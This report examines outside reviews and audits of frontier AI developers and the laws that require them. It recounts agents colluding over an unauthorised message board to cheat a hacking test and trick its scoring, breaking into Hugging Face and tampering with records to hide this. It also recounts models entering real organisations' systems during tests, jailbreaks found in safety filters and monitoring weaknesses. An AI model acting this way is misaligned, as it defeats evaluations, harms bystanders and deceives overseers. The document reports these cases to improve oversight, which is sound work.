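OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so that anyone could download and modify the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that attackers could train the model to ignore its safeguards, and that the company would have no way to add new ones or withdraw access. A review after release would have come too late to prevent such attacks.

Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy of the model as an attacker might, then tested whether its abilities in biology and chemistry or in hacking reached "High", a danger level defined in the company's safety framework. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review this method. The reviewers read an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on an older model, then questioned OpenAI's researchers.

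OpenAI kept the review narrow. It would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR (2025) did not test the whole model or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests, so a small error in ProtocolQA could decide whether OpenAI classed a model as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version of it turned out to have overstated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes to the training data to better prepare the modified copy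 of the model for the test.

OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The company counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the adoptions in METR's table total eight, including five of the six urgent recommendations.

The sixth asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model High. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders could not check that it had kept to them. OpenAI concluded that the modified model did not reach High, and released it. METR had helped improve the tests behind that conclusion but could not confirm the conclusion.

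### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in late August. Each company had ordinary customer access, with some of the safeguards around the models turned off. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or Anthropic's own models to help a simulated user with harmful plans. OpenAI found that the Claude models were less resistant than o3 to some jailbreaks. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to expose invented facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. To their credit, both companies published unflattering results about themselves.

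Each tester was a competitor, so the tests were not third-party reviews. They were mostly black-box. Each company had designed its tests while working on its own models, so a difference in scores might partly reflect the test rather than the models. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, released about three weeks before the results appeared, did better on several of the problems. OpenAI was developing GPT-5 during the tests, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's findings contributed to the improvement.

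### The agents that entered Hugging Face

A review of an actual incident came a year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from another non-profit, Redwood Research. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including their written-out reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

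The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Some also tampered with records to try to disguise their cheating, though they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

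Stronger barriers around a test might prevent another break-in, but they would not remove the agents' inclination to cheat, and the agents might act on it somewhere with weaker barriers.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans for preventing another. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did that week, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them or whether it would be able to stop a similar break-in.

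They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. To get through the records in time, they relied heavily on other OpenAI models, including one that had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing for this analysis, worth roughly $400,000 at list prices. In one case the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong saw the reliance on OpenAI models as a serious weakness, since a model might be lenient towards models like itself. The investigators had no specific evidence that the AI analyst had been lenient on purpose. In future, an auditor could have models from several developers read the records and have people check a random sample.

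One reader argued that the investigation was not independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people again. That goes too far, since the findings embarrassed OpenAI, but the criticism of the terms is fair. National Transportation Safety Board investigators, by contrast, don't need an airline's permission to look at the days before and after a crash.

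OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". The investigators did not see the report before publication, so they could not confirm its contents. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted these investigations to trace how training had produced the agents' motives.

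Preparing for an outside review can also uncover faults. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. The search had missed some records. Staff noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, which had not yet examined anything, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might eventually have noticed the gap anyway, but it noticed in August because it had promised to show METR its records.

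### How METR could accept the conclusion and reject the proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a longer case that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The part on misalignment combines several claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to discover is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model were misaligned. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an independent guide to the 186-page document, explains that the argument starts from the models' limited covert capabilities.

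In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

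These opinions are consistent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose nobody knows whether a model has a 1% or a 50% chance of being misaligned, but everybody agrees that a misaligned model would have only a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then between one in a million and one in 20,000, which is low either way. If a later model were so much more capable that the one in 10,000 became one in ten, the same uncertainty about misalignment would put the risk between 0.1% and 5%.

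| | Risk if the chance of misalignment is 1% | Risk if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model: 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if misaligned | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Strong model: 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe if misaligned | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic becomes weaker as models improve, so Anthropic will need much better evidence about misalignment and safeguards to support the same conclusion about the safety of later models.

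METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR did not reverse its conclusion about the overall risk, which did not depend mainly on monitoring. But someone who read only the public version would probably trust the monitoring too much, and METR could warn readers about this without publishing the examples.

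Anthropic publicly admitted that its monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It had a plausible reason for withholding the specific weaknesses, since a future model might learn them from search engines or training data.

This review was also fairly superficial. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had not yet received the wider access that the company announced that month. It could judge whether Anthropic had made its case, but it couldn't search the company's records for evidence that would strengthen or weaken that case.

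Better access would not have solved the whole problem. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not yet make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Her argument supports publishing the evidence along with the auditor's opinion, so that experts who disagree about what the evidence means can examine it themselves.

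### More access, and more to redact

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that they also got company computers and a place to work. METR had much deeper access than for the October review, and used it to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

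The results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A developer has an interest in deciding that such a threshold is still some way off, so this is a good question for an outsider.

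However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers could not see enough of it to interpret it themselves.

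The terms of publication have varied between reviews. The table includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control.

| Review | Company's power over publication | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | OpenAI had to approve METR's post | Made METR remove a reference to a confidential draft |
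| Pilot study at four companies, 2026 | METR did not need their approval to publish | Nothing important to the conclusions beyond what METR noted |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact | Nothing important to the conclusions beyond what METR noted |
| Anthropic and misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto | No redactions; minor wording changes after its comments |
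| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and used very little of it. A veto can still do harm, because an auditor who knows that a company can stop publication may soften a finding before the company sees it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviews by outsiders who work inside a company, discusses a milder version called an exit clause, which lets a developer withhold an unwelcome report and disclose only that a review took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would see mostly the favourable results. The paper also points out that METR's pilot study left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

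### What became of 1,120 findings

These reviews account for only a small part of what outsiders have found. In a November 2026 Belfer Center study, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined what companies had publicly done about outside findings since March 2023.

The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations up to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Many of these don't call for a repair, such as a finding that a model is good at mathematics or that a safeguard worked. The researchers therefore selected 211 adverse findings that came from empirical work, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

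Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, which required the company to have publicly described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. They found such a response in only 25 cases and none in the other 154 (86%).

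Companies may have fixed some of the 154 serious faults, 86% of the 179 reported, that the study counted as having no response. If a university reported a jailbreak in Tarn's chatbot, Tarn might do nothing, fix the fault the same day without telling anyone, or announce "improved safety" in its next model without mentioning the university. The study would count all three as no response, although the chatbot would be safer in the last two cases. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 faults, the share without a fix would be 77 out of 179, or 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they fixed.

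The researchers still had a good reason for the strict rule. A later model may resist an old jailbreak for reasons unrelated to the report, so counting every improvement as a response would credit companies for coincidences. When a company fixes a flaw secretly, customers also can't tell whether they are still exposed, and other developers don't learn that they may have the same flaw. The 86% figure is best read as a measure of how rarely companies respond publicly.

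The selection could make companies look worse or better than they are. A fault that a tester reported privately and the company fixed before release may never appear in a public report, so the study would leave out some of the companies' best work. But using the companies' safety frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard excludes harms that the frameworks don't cover. The researchers also had to judge whether a response was proportionate, and reasonable people could disagree.

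Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

### Fixes that followed government tests

The best evidence that developers act on outside findings comes from testing by two government bodies. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found in their systems.

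Anthropic had let both bodies test early versions of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. The testers found a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that jailbreak. Because the testers had access to prototypes before deployment, the company could make such changes without exposing customers to the fault.

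AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters. CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. Under some conditions, an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the customer's session. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day, but the product was already on sale.

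These cases differ from most of the 179 findings in ways that probably helped. The testers had special access, knew whom to tell, and reported precise faults that engineers could reproduce. They also reported privately, so the company could fix a fault without embarrassment and then take credit for it. A professor who publishes a paper on a model's general tendency to flatter users has none of these advantages, and engineers can't remove that tendency in a day.

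The cases are also ones that the companies chose to describe. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025) listed at least nine outside groups, including AISI and CAISI, that had tested one developer's model before release. The developer supplied its own summary of the main findings, and testers could publish separately only after it had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. A company that fixed three faults and left a fourth could describe only the three. The government tests show that private cooperation can work well, but not how often it does.

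Sometimes the tester has to make changes too. In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside a further report by AISI. Auditors who test powerful agents can harm bystanders, so their test environments need checking too.

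### What proper follow-up would need

The follow-up to METR's gpt-oss review came close to being good. METR ranked its recommendations by urgency, OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting some, and METR then published its own view of which ones OpenAI had carried out. However, METR had no power to demand the missing thresholds or a date.

Deadlines should depend on the kind of fault. OpenAI closed two security holes in a day, while Anthropic published its analysis of the AISI incident 80 days after AISI's report. Both times may have been reasonable, because closing a hole is often quicker than explaining why a model behaved badly. A developer could have a few days to contain a fault that people might exploit immediately, 30 days to accept or dispute the finding in writing, and 90 days to finish the repair or explain the delay. A 90-day limit is already used in software security and for the government's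 answers to crash investigators.

The developer should then prove that it made the repair. For a faulty safeguard, it should give the auditor the changed version and the results of its own tests; for a faulty procedure, it should provide records showing that staff now follow the new one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document their actions and reasons and submit this record to both the auditor and the body that oversees auditors. If a company disputed a finding, the oversight body would then have the company's reasons.

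The same paper recommends that the auditor retest the system as thoroughly as the fault warrants and check that the repair hasn't damaged something else. The retest needs new requests. Suppose Tarn's filter lets through 12 of 400 dangerous requests, and Tarn trains it to block those 12. If the auditor sends the same 400 again, the filter may block all of them. If the auditor sends 400 new ones and 11 get through, the filter has learned to block the original 12 but has barely improved otherwise. The auditor should also send harmless requests, because a filter that blocks every mention of a virus would pass the test but be useless to a doctor.

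Finally, each serious finding should have a public record, which need not reveal how to exploit the fault. An entry for Tarn might read: "Filter fails on some biological requests. Reported 1 March; Tarn accepted the finding on 9 March; repair failed a retest on 2 May; second repair passed on 20 May." If even that would help an attacker, the auditor could delay the entry until after the repair, with a fixed deadline for publishing it.

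Different readers need different amounts of detail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would give the full report to the company and the oversight body. A business that uses the company's model would receive the findings that affect its use, without the company's trade secrets. The paper also recommends that auditors share anonymous statistics on recurring faults. A public record should also name the companies, because customers choosing between developers need to know which ones are late with repairs.

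## From voluntary promises to legal duties

METR could not make OpenAI reveal its danger thresholds, and no company had to respond to the findings in the Belfer Center study. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits, and members of Congress proposed a stricter federal version. That same year, six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors voluntarily.

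### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models during training and use. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems found. Third, an independent outsider should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

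Reporting to the board helps because a chief executive can bury a private warning more easily than one the directors have read. The description of the outsider is weaker, since *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) reports that it may be an "auditor or evaluator". A company could hire a small testing firm to try out one of its controls and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

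Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House had announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord does allow for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

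The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date.

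Under these dates, the auditor would start a month before the standards it is supposed to check are in place. A good auditor could use January to agree on the scope and criteria, but a less careful one might help write the standards and then audit its own advice, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The board committee could also hold its first meeting on schedule before there are any audit findings to review.

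Auditors want the accord to define an independent audit. Desai has argued for this, as has a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. This is the used-car problem again, with auditors as the sellers. If a thorough audit costs $1 million and a superficial one costs $100,000, and both satisfy the accord, a company that only wants to meet the deadline will buy the cheap one.

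### Why California and New York left audits out

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. A state attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but must first learn of the breach, probably from an incident or an employee.

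Advocates had pushed for audits in both California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the final version dropped them. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, which its sponsors removed before the legislature passed the bill in 2025.

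Neither law gives a reason for leaving out audits. The sponsors most likely gave them up to win support for the rest of their bills. Newsom's veto message had mainly criticised SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, but after losing the whole bill, its sponsor had good reason to propose a lighter one. Critics could also point out that there were few qualified auditors and no accepted standard for them to apply.

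Illinois dealt with that objection by delaying the audits. MultiState notes that this gives people in AI safety about a year and a half to build the expertise. A fixed date also gives audit firms a reason to train staff, which they may not do while demand is uncertain. Virginia was more cautious and ordered a study of whether licensed verification organisations would be feasible, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

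### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets both conditions, whichever is later.

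The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

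The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. Section 10 also requires the developer to publish a report with each new model and bars materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's wording limits the audit to this section, so the auditor need not check incident reports or the protection of whistleblowers. DLA Piper also reads the Act this way, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as covering the whole Act.

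This is a compliance audit, so Tarn could still pass with a framework that says managers "may consider" a delay. The framework has to explain how Tarn decides whether a model is dangerous, but Tarn sets the danger level itself. The required assessment of internal controls may be the most searching part of the audit. It includes checking whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority, so an auditor could report that Tarn's safety chief has never been able to stop a launch.

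Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The Act does not require licensing, fixed terms or a cooling-off period. Auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution on a large scale under rules that were stricter than these in several respects.

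The auditor's access is also limited. The Act entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but it does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking or copying. These restrictions make sense for dangerous information, such as a recipe for a pathogen. But if the developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have little evidence in its files, and nobody could later check whether the audit was any good.

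Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It decides what to redact, but only on grounds such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and it must describe and justify each type of redaction. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The next year's auditor could partly check the redactions, because the redaction rules are also in Section 10.

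A developer that fails to get an audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue. An audit at the second of the AI Assurance Levels could cost as much as the first fine, so the fine alone gives such a company little reason to pay for one. Publicity and the risk of being caught openly defying a law probably matter more.

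An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty in itself, but it may be the attorney general's best evidence that the company broke its framework. The Act also has a gap like the one in the White House accord. Developers must hire an auditor each year, but the Act sets no deadline for the report, so the first one could easily appear in 2029.

### New York's proposed correction

On 15 May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373, a bill that would add an annual outside review to New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The reviewer would check whether the developer had followed its framework and identify where the framework was too vague to check. If Tarn's framework used the phrase "may consider", the reviewer would have to point that out. This falls short of an adequacy audit, since a clear policy can still be weak, but it would make vague wording embarrassing for developers.

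The reviewer would also decide whether the developer's redactions complied with the law and whether its statements to the public and to officials matched the reviewer's findings. This would make it hard for a company to tell customers that its safeguards were excellent when its auditor knew that staff ignored them.

Under S10373, the reviewer itself would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing, and the developer would have to link to it from its website. The state could inspect the full, unredacted report. The public would see less than in Illinois, however, because the bill requires only a summary to be public and exempts the report from public-records requests. Publishing both an independently written summary and a redacted report would be better than publishing either alone.

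Under the bill, developers would still choose their own reviewers, but from 2029 they could hire only those accredited by the state. The bill would let the state temporarily bar a reviewer's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers, and would require the state to set how much access developers must give reviewers. The penalties would match those in Illinois.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

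The bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House is more ambitious. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, text dated 22 July 2026) would create two separate audits and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to supervise the system.

A large frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. The wording closely resembles Illinois's, but the auditor would also have a right of access to the company's records, staff and systems. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by promising very little.

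A very large developer would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally.

The bill measures size over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The test for spending would catch some companies that Illinois misses:

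| Developer | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: revenue of $60 million and AI spending of $1.2 billion over three years | No | Yes | No |
| Tarn: revenue of $800 million last year and $1.5 billion over three years; AI spending of $4 billion over three years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Industry leader: revenue of $20 billion last year and $30 billion over three years; AI spending of $40 billion over three years | Yes | Yes | Yes |

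All three companies are assumed to have trained a model above the computing threshold. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, which is a mistake if training becomes efficient enough for a developer to build a dangerous model and stay below them.

At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. These rules would put into law two general recommendations for audits, that findings should expire and that auditors should check repairs.

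Sending an IVO's report to the government and the developer at the same time stops the developer from negotiating the findings before the government sees them. It also prevents the developer from first using its records to correct simple errors, such as a wrong launch date. A short period for factual corrections, with the original draft kept for inspectors, would solve this.

If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. In less urgent cases, the developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day that it failed to hire an IVO, refused access or did not respond to a report. None of the listed penalties is for rejecting a repair that the IVO recommends, though the Under Secretary's regulations might require developers to make such repairs.

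### The case for and against the bill

The best argument for the FRONTIER Act is that it would have an assessor judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. METR has tried to do this in its reviews, but only when a developer agreed to take part. The bill would give the assessor a legal right of access, and a government official could act on the findings.

Its definition of "good enough" is debatable. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 5% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster, like those used in aviation, would almost certainly rule it out. The definition also rewards optimistic estimates of benefits, which the developer is in the best position to exaggerate. Its defenders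 could reply that any limit involves weighing benefits against risks, and that a law should make this comparison explicit.

Industry has objected to licensed auditors in general, as NetChoice did when Obernolte and Lori Trahan released an earlier draft in June. Trade secrets are a manageable problem. A more serious problem is that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the person who licenses IVOs, so an administration that disliked strict findings could change who was allowed to make them. The PCAOB is an example of an overseer that weakened when the political officials above it changed.

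The licensing schedule also has a loophole. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never issued a licence.

Another disputed provision would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt any auditor. But this protection would also give auditors less reason to be careful.

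Under the bill, an IVO could instead lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. This threat should discourage lenient reports, but it could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending dozens of fixes, leaving the developer to guess which ones matter. Requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations, as METR did for OpenAI, would help.

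Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Without licences, experienced non-profits could start work at once and a hostile official could not shut them out, but a developer could also pick an inexperienced or friendly evaluator. A temporary licence for organisations with a record of published work would get audits started while still limiting who could conduct them.

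The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

### Whether federal law should override state law

The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks. A company that trains one model for the whole country could reasonably object if each state required a different audit.

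So far, the state laws on frontier safety are closer to the emerging national standard that DLA Piper sees than to the patchwork that Levi and colleagues describe. All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and the other two give 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours can meet all three deadlines. Only Illinois requires an audit, so the states' audit requirements don't conflict yet.

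If a federal law overrode state audit rules before federal audits began, developers could face no compulsory audit for a while. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027 and it cancelled state audit rules immediately. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would not happen. Federal compliance audits would not be due until July 2028. If the first IVO got its licence at the end of 2028, the largest developers could wait until the end of 2029 to hire one. An override should therefore take effect only when the federal audits begin.

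Illinois has a gentler solution. Its Act directs the state's emergency management agency to identify federal rules that are at least as strict in the relevant respects, including on third-party audits. A developer can then follow those rules instead of the state's, but breaking them also counts as a violation in Illinois. Companies avoid duplicate work, and the state can still act if federal officials do not.

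The FRONTIER Act would also leave states some power to enforce it. A state attorney general could choose to receive reports, and could sue for penalties unless the federal government was already suing over the same violation. This power would be valuable under a federal administration that had little interest in enforcement. But it would not let a state ask for a better audit than the federal one, in the way that Illinois went further than California.

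### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

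A company that signs the code agrees that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, will evaluate its model. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one whose risks it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is realistic because there are so few qualified evaluators, but it could become an easy excuse, so regulators should ask whom the company approached and what terms it offered.

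The code mainly concerns model tests. An evaluator could satisfy it without reading board minutes or asking whether a manager had overruled the safety team. The company reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Act, the law behind the code, is much stronger than any American audit law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it complies.

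### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members, that supervises American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them.

FINRA has authority because the law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels generally cannot carry on that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its punishments. An AI body with voluntary members and no regulator above it would have none of this power, and would add little more than a permanent office to the meetings that the White House accord already promises.

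A properly empowered body could suit AI in some ways. It could pay its inspectors better than a government agency does and change technical standards faster than Congress changes laws. It could also assign auditors to developers and charge developers a levy, so that none of them paid its own auditor.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. If six AI companies funded a similar body equally, each would provide about 17% of its money, and two or three acting together could probably weaken a rule they disliked. To limit that influence, most of the board would have to come from outside the industry, and the law would have to set the levy.

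FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had mishandled several warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud, partly because they doubted that they had authority over his products. An AI body with authority over only released models could likewise mishandle warnings about unreleased agents that cause harm in tests.

### When competitors agree on safety rules

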